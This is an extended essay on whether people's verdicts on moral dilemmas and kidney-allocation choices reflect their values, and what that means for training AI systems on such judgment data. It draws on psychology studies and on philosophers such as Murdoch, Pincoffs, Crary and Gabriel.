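# Whether Moral Judgments Given in Studies Represent People's Values, and What Follows for Training AI on Them

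## The inference from a moral verdict to a person's values

Much of what researchers know about morality comes from asking people to judge short, mostly invented cases. Psychologists use the answers to study how moral thinking works. Some computer scientists treat the answers as evidence of what people value and build an AI system's goals or standards from that evidence, which they call value learning. This depends on inferring a person's values from their verdict on a case, and the verdict alone does not justify that inference.

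In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer chooses which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient is described by four features: the decades of life the transplant would add, the number of child dependents, the drinks per day before diagnosis, and the number of serious crimes in the patient's past. After the volunteer has judged sixty pairs, a statistical program looks for the set of numbers, one per feature, that best reproduces the choices. Researchers read those numbers as the priority the volunteer gives to years of life, dependents, sobriety and a clean record. A system that uses the numbers can keep choosing between patients after the session ends.

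The volunteer gave a set of moral judgments. A moral judgment, or verdict, is a person's stated answer to whether an act, choice or person is right, wrong, permissible or better than another. A value is something a person treats as important in deciding how to live and act, whether or not anyone has asked about it. A moral commitment is a value or principle that a person endorses on reflection and tries to live by, even if they sometimes fail. The volunteer may never have compared two strangers by their drinking before this session, so that verdict may be new, but if she cares about children growing up with their parents, she has probably cared about it for years.

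Judgment data are collections of verdicts that researchers use to study people or to train or test a model. Researchers often reuse these data for a new purpose. Boerstler and colleagues used kidney choices to study whether people repeat their answers, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) later used the same choices to build models of how people decide.

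### Four ways of asking

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person would spare several others. The best-known group of these dilemmas began as a philosophical argument. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. Foot compared the driver to a judge who can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man, and asked why most people would have the driver steer but would be appalled at the judge. One possible answer was the doctrine of double effect, under which it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it.

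The two versions psychologists now use most come from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto the one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006), a thought experiment produces responses that competing ethical theories must accommodate. How the respondent lives hardly matters for that purpose, and neither Foot nor Thomson was trying to measure anyone's values.

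The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues then put the cases to volunteers in a brain scanner and found that most accepted flipping the switch while fewer accepted the push, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* recounts. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) gathered the largest collection of answers, from 70,000 visitors to a website, for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged over countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice at the switch and 51 percent on the footbridge.

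Labels for moral judgments often become labels for the people who make them. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* follows the common practice of classing a "yes" to either case as a utilitarian judgment (based on outcomes) and a "no" as a deontological one (based on duties and rules). This is harmless as a label for an answer, but Barrett (2026) observes in *Morality* that some researchers see the trolley problem as a test of whether people are consequentialists or deontologists. The website's own figures count against that reading. Everyone in the sample answered both questions, and in the average country 81 percent said yes at the switch and 51 percent said yes on the footbridge, so at least 30 percent said yes at the switch and no on the footbridge. The test would have to classify those people as consequentialists by one answer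 and deontologists by the other.

Story ratings have an older source in Jean Piaget's research on children. In 1932, he told children about John, who opens a door and unknowingly smashes fifteen cups, and Henry, who breaks one cup while reaching for forbidden jam, then asked them which boy was naughtier and why. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment* reprints the pair. Present-day versions usually replace the question with a scale. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used 21 one-line stories, such as one about a boy who skips a queue because his friend works there, and had respondents rate each from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* drew on 150 stories about subjects such as lending money, lying and infidelity, with 13 ratings for each, including moral appropriateness. These stories are much closer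 to ordinary life than trolley problems are, but respondents are still judging what somebody else did.

A pairwise comparison shows two options and asks which the respondent would choose. Its use on moral questions goes back at least to 1927, when Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, borrowed it from psychophysics, the measurement of how strongly people perceive physical stimuli. Thurstone paired 19 offences in every possible way, making 171 pairs, and had 266 Chicago students underline the more serious offence in each pair. The instructions told them to underline one even if they had to guess, so a student who thought two crimes equally bad could not record that opinion. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the same format for kidney allocation in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They showed 289 online workers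 28 pairs of patients each and turned the choices into scores that an allocation algorithm could use to break ties.

In value questionnaires, people report their values directly instead of judging a case. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank lists of values, such as freedom, honesty and family security, by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Shalom Schwartz later had people rate a longer list one by one. This directness is an advantage for anyone building a record of values, but the answers are self-descriptions. Ranking honesty first doesn't require a person to choose between honesty and something else that matters in a particular situation.

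### From clicks to weights

The pairwise task is the one that lends itself most directly to modelling, because a standard formula connects choices to weights. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to each participant separately, it reads:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = Σ wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the person picks patient A or patient B. The index j runs over the features, aⱼ and bⱼ are the two patients' values on feature j, and wⱼ is the weight the person gives that feature. The program finds the weights that make the observed clicks most probable.

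Suppose the fitted weights are 0.5 for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of life gained. Patient A has two dependents and would gain 5 years; patient B has none and would gain 20. Dependents contribute 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1.0 in A's favour, and years contribute 0.1 × (5 − 20) = −1.5. The sum is −0.5, so P(A) = 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. The model therefore predicts that this volunteer would give B the kidney about 62% of the time.

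The ratio of the two weights is the most meaningful part of these numbers, so on this fit one dependent offsets five years of life. Multiplying both weights by ten keeps the exchange rate at five years per dependent but lowers P(A) to below 0.01. Large weights therefore mean that the choices follow the pattern closely, which does not show that the person cares more.

Freedman and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own scores. Their top patient, a 30-year-old light drinker with no other major illness, scored 1.00, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. Under the model, the first would be chosen over the second about 81 percent of the time. They pointed out that this does not make saving the first more than four times as important. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, their simulated kidney exchange matched nearly the same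 patients, so the ranking was almost all that mattered for breaking ties.

Weights estimated from many people's pooled judgments may not describe any one of them. Thurstone's reasoning began with one observer judging the same pair many times, but he then applied the mathematics to 266 students who each judged it once, a step he called "a weak point in the argument". If one person chooses A with probability 0.38, that suggests the person wavers or the model has missed something. In a group, the same figure can arise when 38% of people are certain of A and the other 62% are equally certain of B. Freedman and colleagues pooled all respondents into a single set of scores, and *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that the preferences behind those scores "varied greatly".

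Even for one person, the formula assumes that every feature counts in proportion to its amount and that the contributions add up. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney choices and found that 10 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. If someone thinks drinking doesn't matter up to a point but counts heavily against a patient beyond it, the formula still gives every drink the same weight.

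### What has to be true for the weights to represent values

A model can fit a volunteer's clicks well and still only summarize them. Four more conditions must hold before anyone can call it a model of the volunteer's values.

For a person's verdicts to show her values, her answers have to be stable. Response stability is the share of times a person gives her own most frequent answer when a question is repeated. Boerstler and colleagues note that most surveys of this kind ask each question only once and so assume that answers are stable. When they repeated questions about kidney allocation over two weeks, some participants changed their answers. Even stable answers may not reflect a person's values. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed described shortcuts that simplified the decisions. A volunteer who decides in the first minute to favor the patient who drinks less, and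 always follows that rule, will be perfectly stable, but the rule may only be a way to get through sixty screens.

Verdicts can show what matters to a person only if the cases include it. Coverage is the degree to which the situations in a dataset match the range of situations it is meant to represent. A study by Freedman and colleagues shows unusually clearly how coverage narrows. They first asked 100 people to name attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, health behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times, and only the top three were used in the pairs of patients that respondents chose between. This was a sensible way to keep the task short, but a respondent who cared most about dependents had no way to show it, and collecting more answers could not have revealed the omission. The gap is far wider beyond kidney allocation,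 because choices between kidney patients involve no friendships, promises or colleagues.

Her answers also have to bear on her conduct or her commitments. Predictive validity is how well answers on a measure predict something else, in this case what people do. The volunteer's fitted weight on drinking could be strongly negative even though she drives her alcoholic brother to his clinic every Thursday. Her clicks would be consistent with a considered view about scarce organs that has no bearing on how she treats people who drink, but also with a resentment that she overrides each week out of loyalty. Conduct can't settle every case either, because people fall short of principles they sincerely hold. If someone condemns queue-jumping and then jumps a queue, she may have had no commitment behind her verdict, or she may have had one and failed to keep it that day. Distinguishing these cases requires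 evidence of what she endorses on reflection, as well as a record of what she did.

Finally, the pattern has to carry over to new cases. External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds outside the study. A new case may closely resemble the ones studied, such as another pair of patients described by the same four features, or it may be very different. The fitted formula gives an output for every pair those features can describe, but it has no terms for whether a surgeon should admit a mistake. Even real kidney decisions differ from the study's cases, because they involve clinical compatibility, logistics and regulation. For that reason, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares AI models with human respondents on such choices, limits its conclusions to value judgments in simplified cases. Foot noticed a similar difference in the tram case: "In real life it would hardly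 ever be certain" that the man on the other track would die. The participants can also be unrepresentative. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their 70,000 participants were young, college-educated men.

How much of this a builder needs depends on how the weights will be used. A hospital that wants a rule for breaking ties between kidney patients needs consistent answers about the right features from the right people, and it can ignore the Thursday drives to the clinic. Someone who wants a record of what the volunteer values can't ignore them. Nor can a developer who trains a general-purpose language model (an AI system that learns from text to produce text) on verdicts like hers and expects it to act on her values in situations she never saw.

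## Deciding what the judgments are meant to stand for

Before checking whether a volunteer's choices about who gets a kidney are representative, researchers need to say what those choices are meant to represent. There are at least four possibilities, and each leads to a different interpretation of the volunteer who gives patients lower priority for drinking and drives her alcoholic brother to his clinic every Thursday.

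If the target is her verdicts, the task is to predict her answer about the next pair of patients, and her preference for the sober one is what the builder wants. If the target is her conduct, the Thursday drives count, and her clicks matter only if they help predict what she does. The target could also be what she endorses on reflection. If she spent an hour talking to a doctor about addiction and decided that drinking shouldn't count against a patient at all, the builder would then treat her original clicks as mistakes to correct. A fourth possible target is her character and ideals, meaning the sort of person she is and is trying to be. Perhaps she wants above all to be someone who doesn't give up on people, which may never come up in a choice between two strangers.

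### How much lies outside verdicts

One scheme divides moral psychology into five areas: behaviour, judgments, sanctions, emotions and communication. Suppose a man presents a report at work without mentioning that a colleague wrote half of it. His omission counts as behaviour even if he forgot, because that area includes negligence as well as deliberate acts. If someone else in the room thinks he did wrong, that is a judgment. His colleague's anger and his own guilt are emotions. If she complains about him or stops sharing her drafts, she is imposing a sanction. His excuse, his apology and any forgiveness she offers are communication. A survey question about this story would usually ask how wrong the omission was, and so would collect only a judgment.

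It would also capture little of the judgment. People also state what the rules require, assign blame and assess character, and these judgments can differ. Someone might think the omission was bad but barely blame the man because he forgot. It would also miss praise, which researchers have studied less than blame. Praise is not blame in reverse, because people blame someone to bring them back into line with a norm and praise someone for going beyond what the norm asks. Giving a kidney to a stranger and eating a sandwich get the same score on a scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong".

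Deciding what to do and judging someone else's decision involve many of the same norms and reasons. But the psychological processes differ, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Moral life between decisions

All five areas centre on acts and on how people respond to them. Some philosophers think that this already leaves out too much.

The Irish-British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch argued for this in *The Idea of Perfection* (The Yale Review, 1964). The essay is one of three in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* calls the main source for philosophers who write about her. She attacked a picture of the moral person that she found in the work of her contemporary Stuart Hampshire and, less openly, in much of the philosophy of her day. In that picture, a person surveys the facts, forms a clear intention and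 acts, and what goes on in the mind is at best a shadow of what observers could see. Murdoch compared this person to a shopper who inspects the goods objectively and then chooses. Study participants are in a very similar position when a screen shows them two patients and four features.

Murdoch's counterexample is a mother, M, who feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude, and tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and thinks her son has married beneath him. But M is very correct, so she behaves beautifully to D throughout and never shows her opinion. Murdoch adds that the couple may have emigrated, or that D may be dead, so that whatever happens next happens entirely in M's mind.

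M could spend the rest of her life resenting that her poor son married a vulgar woman, but she begins to suspect herself. She admits that she is old-fashioned and conventional, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and tells herself, "Let me look again." She reflects on D deliberately and gradually comes to see her as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. D has not changed, and neither has M's behaviour towards her.

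Murdoch holds that M has been doing something worthwhile. She calls it attention, a word she borrowed from Simone Weil for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Attention matters to choice because people can choose only among the things they see, and they develop their way of seeing slowly, through small efforts that nobody would call decisions. She writes that by the time an important choice arrives, "most of the business of choosing is already over".

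In a survey, the researcher has already decided how to describe the case. The respondent is told that a patient is a heavy drinker with two dependents, and starts from there. M's difficulty came earlier, in working out whether "vulgar" was a fair word for D.

In this example, though, M's conduct reveals less than her verdicts would. A complete film of her dealings with D would show no change, but her honest opinions of D before and after would differ. Murdoch considers the idea that M's change consists only in what she would now say, and rejects it because it could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in between. A researcher who collected both opinions would learn the result of M's effort but miss the effort itself. The researcher would also have to ask about D, because stock cases about strangers would probably miss the change completely.

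Murdoch grants that M might be deluding herself, perhaps because she can't bear to think of her son as unfortunate. She also denies that insight matters more than action, and accepts that people paying a bill act much as her opponents describe. The example establishes that an inner change can have some moral importance, but not that it matters as much as how M treats people.

Edmund Pincoffs objected to the kind of question that moral philosophers ask. His 1971 article "Quandary Ethics" opens by describing a consensus that ethics deals with "situations in which it is difficult to know what one should do" and looks for rules and principles to resolve them (quoted in Huff, *What Does Knowledge Have to do with Ethics?*). Pincoffs thought this emphasis was recent and distorting. According to *Quandary Ethics* (2007), a reader's notes on the article, he contrasted it with Aristotle's study of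 which qualities of character to cultivate and which to avoid.

The same notes record Pincoffs's comparison with traffic court. A court doesn't care that a driver was hurrying to a concert, because it is deciding what anyone in that position had to do. Pincoffs thought much of moral life is different. If school segregation is one of a man's main concerns in life, and people associate him with the school board's decision about it, he may be obliged to attend a board meeting even if his neighbour isn't. A survey that asks what "one" should do doesn't capture this difference. If the two men answered honestly for themselves, a researcher would record a disagreement, although each might be right about his own case.

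Pincoffs thought moral problems were overemphasized, not worthless, but he came to attack ethical theory in general. The publisher's description of his 1986 book *Quandaries and Virtues*, on the National Humanities Center's website, quotes him calling ethical theories threats to "moral sanity and balance". Louden (1994), in *On Pincoffs's Conception of Ethics*, disputes nearly all of this attack, including the claims that modern ethics is merely a set of universal rules and that it reduces morality to conscientiousness. A builder can use the narrower point, that moral problems are overemphasized, without settling that argument, and it has some empirical support. Huff and his colleagues studied people in computing whom they regarded as moral exemplars, and found that these people had built their careers over time around particular goals, such as helping disabled people or reforming privacy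 law. Their careers were not mainly a series of ethical decisions, and a list of their verdicts on dilemmas might not mention those goals at all.

### Moral thought without moral words

Alice Crary's *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007) goes further than either of them, arguing that people can think morally about any subject, in any vocabulary, and not only when they apply concepts such as "right", "cruel" or "kind". To use any concept, she argues, a person needs a sense of which similarities between things are important. That sense is part of a practical orientation to the world, which "cannot help but encode a moral outlook" (quoted in Kirchin's review of the book). For example, a nurse who writes in the handover notes that a patient ate alone again uses no moral word, but she noticed it and thought the next shift ought to know. A moral dataset built by searching for "wrong" and "should" would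 leave out her sentence.

Much of Crary's evidence comes from novels. She uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of two sisters in Jane Austen, Elizabeth and Jane Bennet. Elizabeth is dangerously sure of her assessments of people, while Jane is so diffident that she doesn't notice when others take advantage of her. Both descriptions concern how the sisters see people, not whether a particular act is right or wrong. Reviewing *Beyond Moral Judgment*, Richter infers that bad moral thinking includes blindness, insensitivity and lack of imagination as well as bad verdicts. A person can judge every case she is given correctly and still fail to see that someone in front of her is suffering.

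Kirchin agrees with this conclusion but doubts that Crary's argument supports it. Crary ties it to an account of objectivity on which a judgment can be correct even though only someone with certain human sensitivities could make it. Kirchin accepts that account, but points out that someone could accept it and still hold that moral judgments draw only on distinctively moral sensitivities. He also complains that Crary never explains what makes a concept moral, which leaves it unclear whether diffidence is one. She needs a boundary between moral and other concepts in order to claim that moral thought crosses it, but a firm boundary makes it harder to count diffidence as part of moral life. Kirchin also suspects that her opponent is "something of a bogey man", since she discusses no one in detail who thinks morality consists only of verdicts.

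Grau, in *Critical Study of Beyond Moral Judgment, by Alice Crary*, is also sympathetic, but worries that Crary confuses the moral with the meaningful. She describes a moral outlook as a view of what matters most in life, and for some people that is playing the cello, which nobody would call a moral matter. Grau also worries that if people deepen their concepts in their own ways, as Murdoch also thought they do, they may end up with private moral visions and no way to settle disputes. Grau looks for a remedy in Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope*, a study of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow Nation. On Lear's account, after the United States destroyed the way of life in which the Crow understood courage, Plenty Coups led them through the loss by stripping the concept down until it could apply in their new world, so that moral progress came from making it thinner and more public.

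These objections damage Crary's argument more than her examples, but people building a moral dataset still face a practical difficulty. If almost any sentence can express a moral outlook, nobody can say what the dataset should be a sample of. Crary does not supply a boundary, so the builders have to draw one, and where it should go depends on what the data are for.

### The case for verdicts

People judge each other all the time, and their judgments have consequences whether or not they predict how the person judging would act. Some psychologists made this point after an experiment in which answers to trolley dilemmas failed to predict whether participants would shock one mouse to spare five. They argued that almost everyone will have opinions about people who decide whom to sacrifice, though hardly anyone will ever have to make that decision. Hypothetical cases can show what people think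 their community's moral rules are, what they think the rules should be, and how they will judge someone who acts.

People rely on such judgments when they choose whom to vote for and associate with. When they decide how far to trust someone based on that person's answer to a dilemma, they give a lot of weight to what they would have chosen themselves. They also tend to judge harshly anyone who chooses the sacrifice, and some psychologists suspect this helps explain why people dislike health economists, who have to put a price on lives. Yet many of these critics would probably make the sacrifice themselves if they had to decide. A system that copied their verdicts would then behave differently from one that copied their actions, though both could be accurate copies.

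This is a good defence of using people's verdicts as evidence of how they judge. Anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that the same data show how respondents would act, or how they would want a machine to act. The defence also assumes that answers to a few lines of text resemble the judgments people pass in everyday life, often on someone they know and after hearing that person's excuse.

### Conduct and reflection as standards

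Conduct is not a neutral standard for people's values either, because people sometimes do things they condemn. If a father believes in patience but shouts at his children most evenings, a system that learned his values from his conduct would learn that he favours shouting. His regret wouldn't prove that the shouting is a lapse. If he had regretted it for ten years without changing, an observer might reasonably doubt his commitment to patience.

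*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives further reasons to doubt that behaviour has special authority. Ignorance or addiction can lead people to choose things that harm them. Some of their preferences concern how other people live, and some are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A system that served the wants they display would then help keep them in that position. Ordinary behaviour also provides little evidence about emergencies and other rare situations. Even where there is plenty of behaviour to observe, many different sets of goals would explain it equally well.

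Judgments could instead stand for what people endorse on reflection, which would allow the father to disown his shouting. Gabriel considers a version of this in which a system does what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Nobody observes those wants, so someone has to estimate them by choosing a filter and applying it to the wants people actually have. The kidney volunteer might drop her objection to drinkers after an hour with an addiction doctor and return to it after an hour with a donor's widow. Information also doesn't guarantee decency. On David Hume's view, which Gabriel cites, a fully informed and perfectly efficient reasoner can have any goal, including a cruel one.

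### What the data cannot settle

Gabriel's more general argument applies to all of these targets. Data about people, however much is collected, are facts about what they do or believe. Those facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do, because the people could be mistaken. An accurate survey of the free citizens of ancient Athens would probably have found wide acceptance of slavery, and a larger sample would only have measured that acceptance more precisely.

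Some technical methods let a system work out its goals from examples, so nobody has to write moral principles down. Gabriel argues that developers who use these methods still face a moral question in choosing the examples. A developer who wants a system to imitate a moral expert has to pick the expert. One who wants it to learn from everybody has to decide whether to include people whose behaviour is plainly unethical.

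Gabriel's argument holds even against the reply that "right" just means whatever people would endorse after enough reflection. If that definition were correct, good evidence of what people would endorse would settle what is right, but the definition is a philosophical claim that no survey could establish.

Data on people's moral judgments can still be useful, and Gabriel accepts that there may be good reasons to train systems to understand people's values and intuitions. If there are no moral facts, it may even be prudent to align a system with a community's moral beliefs, since shared values help people cooperate. He proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, instead of looking for the true moral theory.

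### Letting the use pick the target

A builder who wants to predict public reaction should try to capture the verdicts people give. If a hospital needs to know how a town will react to a new rule for allocating kidneys, it should ask people like the town's residents to judge the rule, described the way residents are likely to hear it described. For this prediction, it doesn't matter whether the residents live by the standards they apply, and what they would think after a month of discussion matters only if the hospital plans to hold that discussion.

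To advise one person, an adviser needs to know her own commitments and ideals. Her judgments about trolley cases are weak evidence of these, and the average respondent's are weaker still, because on Pincoffs's view the right course for her may depend on who she is. A record of her commitments and ideals should include the cello, even though it isn't a moral matter. It should also include her conduct, so that the adviser can raise it with her. For example, an adviser who knows that the father shouts can ask him about it, but shouldn't assume that he approves of shouting or that he is a hypocrite.

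None of the four targets is enough for a system whose actions affect people who never chose it. Somebody has to adopt principles and be able to defend them to those people. Verdicts are useful as a warning of what they will find intolerable, and evidence about reflection helps separate the objections that survive argument from those that don't. People's basic interests need separate protection, or the system will give too little to those who have learned to ask for little. If a hospital lets public verdicts break ties between kidney patients, the verdicts have authority because the hospital gave it to them and can answer for that decision. The same step is much harder to justify for a general-purpose assistant, whose actions affect people who would disagree about the verdicts.

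## Comparing the situations in the data with everyday moral life

Once a builder has chosen a target, they can check coverage fairly simply by comparing how common each kind of situation is in the dataset with how common it is in the lives of the people whose values the data should represent. If 5 percent of the items concern letting down a friend or relative, but such cases make up about a quarter of the moral problems those people report, the dataset has too few of them.

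The result depends on which kinds of situations the dataset's builder lists. If the list has no heading for broken promises, the builder won't find out that the data lacks them. Whether everyday life is the right comparison depends on what the data is for. It suits data meant to record what someone values, or to train a system that will advise people on whatever they bring to it, but not data used to set a rule for allocating kidneys.

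### How realistic the usual cases are

Psychologists have made heavy use of sacrificial dilemmas, which bear little resemblance to everyday moral life. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted at least 136 papers since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported new experiments. They worried that psychologists were learning how people respond to a few strange stories and treating the results as a general account of moral judgment.

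Bauman and colleagues ran a small survey on each of three kinds of realism. A study has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble things that happen in their lives, and psychological realism if it engages the same mental processes that operate outside the study.

In a test of whether people take trolley problems seriously, 84 undergraduates read either the switch or the footbridge case and said whether it was funny. Some 63 percent of those who read the footbridge case found at least a little humour in it, compared with 33 percent for the switch case. People who are amused by a death in a story are probably not judging it as they would judge a real one.

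A sample of 223 online workers rated the mundane realism of five scenarios on a seven-point scale. The footbridge case averaged 3.5 and the switch case 3.9, compared with 6.4 for a scenario about gay marriage and 6.5 for one about abortion. The marriage and abortion scenarios asked what a couple or a pregnant woman should be able to do, so they aren't quite the same kind of question. Still, both trolley cases scored below the middle of the scale.

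People usually feel uncomfortable about having a friend, doctor or colleague who rejects their moral convictions. Bauman and colleagues used this in their survey on psychological realism, which asked 48 people how comfortable they would be with someone who gave the opposite answer to a trolley problem. Stronger conviction went with less comfort among those who found the case relatively realistic, but there was no reliable link at average levels of perceived realism. This is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the result for the switch case only just passed the usual statistical threshold. It does fit what the researchers saw in their own classrooms, where students were curious about a classmate who would push the man and did not shun that classmate.

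Removing sceptical participants doesn't fully solve the problem. In two experiments in 2009, Greene and colleagues excluded participants who said they couldn't take the description seriously, 5 percent in one experiment and 12 percent in the other. Doubts about whether the push or the switch would really work still affected the remaining participants' choices.

Bauman and colleagues suggested that psychologists keep the trade-off in moral dilemmas but change the setting, for example to a manager who has to decide whom to lay off. That would make each case more believable, but even a large set of realistic stories about layoffs would leave out other everyday moral situations, such as keeping a friend's secret.

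### Cases about nobody in particular

Most stock cases also leave out basic details about the people in them. Hester and Gray, in *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers*, examined 52 frequently used trolley-type dilemmas. Only 46 percent gave the general age of everyone involved, 6 percent gave everyone's gender, and none gave everyone's race. In a collection of 91 short vignettes about a wider range of wrongs, 64 percent gave everyone's age and 56 percent gave everyone's gender, but again none gave everyone's race.

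When a story leaves out details about a person, participants probably fill them in. In unpublished data, Hester and Gray found that people who imagined "a man" or "a woman" mostly pictured someone in early or middle adulthood. They also argue, from other research, that American participants are likely to imagine a white man when a story doesn't specify. Participants asked to judge "someone" may therefore be judging a particular sort of person whom the researcher didn't choose.

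Relationships matter even more for everyday cases, because they can change what the act is. Hester and Gray compare someone who wants money to babysit a child with a grandmother who wants money to babysit her granddaughter. The first is looking for work. Whether the grandmother is doing anything wrong depends on what people in her family expect of each other, and a story about "someone" and "a child" leaves those expectations out.

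Adding identities to the cases quickly increases the number of participants a study needs. Suppose a researcher varies the race and gender of both the person judging and the person judged, and also the religion and politics of the person judging, with two options for each. That makes 64 combinations, so at 50 participants per combination, one story needs 3,200 participants. Hester and Gray therefore advise researchers to use theory and earlier findings to choose which features to vary. A builder can also use evidence about which relationships people's moral problems usually involve.

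### Reasoning about Heinz and about oneself

Before trolley problems became popular, the best-known case in moral psychology was Lawrence Kohlberg's story about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist charges $2,000 for a small dose of a drug that might save her, ten times what it cost him to make. Heinz can raise only about half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for less or wait for the rest. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should steal the drug. He was interested in their reasons, which he sorted into a sequence of stages running from avoiding punishment, through concern for relationships and social order, to general principles of justice.

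The psychologists Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton argued in 2005 that people don't have a single way of reasoning about moral problems, and that they often reason at lower stages about dilemmas from their own lives than about Kohlberg's, such as Heinz's. *Real-Life Moral Judgment*, a work from Simon Fraser University, includes a study that allows this comparison. Forty men and forty women judged Kohlberg's dilemmas and four that they had lived through, two about antisocial behaviour and two about helping. Their moral judgment varied from one dilemma to another but did not differ overall between men and women.

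One plausible reason is that answering Heinz's problem has no consequences for the respondent. When someone explains why she didn't visit her father in hospital, her answer has consequences for her and perhaps for him. She may want to excuse herself. She may also have reasons that would score low on Kohlberg's scale but suit the situation, such as that he never visited her.

Krebs and Denton concluded that psychologists should replace Kohlberg's approach with a more pragmatic one, closer to everyday social behaviour. Gibbs (2006) called this premature, although he noted that many of Kohlberg's own successors also thought the model inadequate. Either way, which evidence is better for an AI builder depends on the target. The woman's reasoning about her father is better evidence of conduct than her reasoning about Heinz. If the target is what she endorses on reflection, her answer about Heinz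 may be better evidence, because she has no conduct of her own to excuse. But that answer is about theft and medicine, and may not show what she would think, on reflection, about hospital visits.

### What artificial cases are good for

Experimenters have good reason to use artificial cases, because ordinary situations mix many causes together. Bauman and colleagues discuss Douglas Mook's well-known 1983 defence of such experiments. An experiment can show that something can happen without showing how often it does. If the result supports a theory, researchers can apply the theory outside the laboratory, even if the laboratory situation never occurs there. Geneticists learn about human heredity from fruit flies because DNA works in much the same way in both. But studying fruit flies would not teach them about human bones, and Mook also required that an experiment engage the process it is meant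 to study.

Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, gives an example of what controlled cases can reveal. People with strong psychopathic traits accept sacrifices more often than others do, but this doesn't by itself show concern for the greater number. In the usual dilemmas, causing harm always produces the better outcome, so an indifferent person and a concerned one can give the same answer. Researchers therefore added cases in which the harm did not produce a better outcome. Across the whole set, people with strong psychopathic traits showed less aversion to causing harm and less concern for outcomes. A diary of ordinary life probably wouldn't separate aversion to harm from concern for outcomes, because it wouldn't contain the matching cases.

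Conway also argues that sacrificial choices are common outside the laboratory, such as when judges imprison people to protect others or professors fail students to maintain standards. Guy Kahane, who replied to him in the same symposium, agrees that some real choices have this structure. But he doubts that trolley cases reveal much about other dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to a friend when that would harm someone else, or whether to send one's children to a private school that other parents can't afford. He thinks anyone who claims that the same psychology is at work in both has to show it.

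The defence of artificial cases works for theories about causes, but not for someone who fits weights to verdicts or trains a model on them, because the result depends on the mix of cases used. Controlled cases can still help a builder decide what data to collect. For example, if replacing "a stranger" with "your sister" reverses many people's verdicts, the dataset needs cases about sisters.

### Three measurements of daily moral life

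The check also requires figures for daily life. Researchers have tried to get these by prompting people during the day, recording them, and collecting the problems they write about.

In *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each time, participants said whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour and, if so, described it. Of their 13,240 reports, 28.9 percent included a moral or immoral event.

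About half of the events (50.6 percent) concerned care or harm. Hofmann and colleagues began with the five headings of moral foundations theory, a popular classification of moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These covered 80.1 percent of events. They also used a more recently proposed heading for liberty, and added honesty and self-discipline because they needed them to classify what participants described. Honesty accounted for 12.8 percent of events, nearly as much as fairness. A builder who sorted a dataset under only the original five headings could fail to notice that it had no cases about honesty.

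Sometimes participants were the target of someone else's moral or immoral act, rather than judging another person or deciding what to do. These events had the strongest association with how happy they felt at that moment. A dataset of verdicts on strangers usually doesn't include judgments from people in this position.

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, suspected that asking people about morality inflates estimates of how often it comes up. They asked 581 American online workers how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the average across four ways of asking was 21.5 percent. They also used recordings from 542 other people, whose phones had run an app that captured brief snippets of sound throughout the day. At least three trained assistants checked each transcript for moral content, which appeared in 4.7 percent of the 50,961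 snippets. The researchers also ran a trained model on 111,886 private Facebook posts, and it labeled 2.2 percent as having moral content.

The recordings came from whatever earlier studies the team could use. The participants were people in a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and older adults in Tucson. These groups may not talk the way other Americans do. They talked about purity, a category that includes religious talk, more often than fairness, and the researchers attribute this largely to the meditation group.

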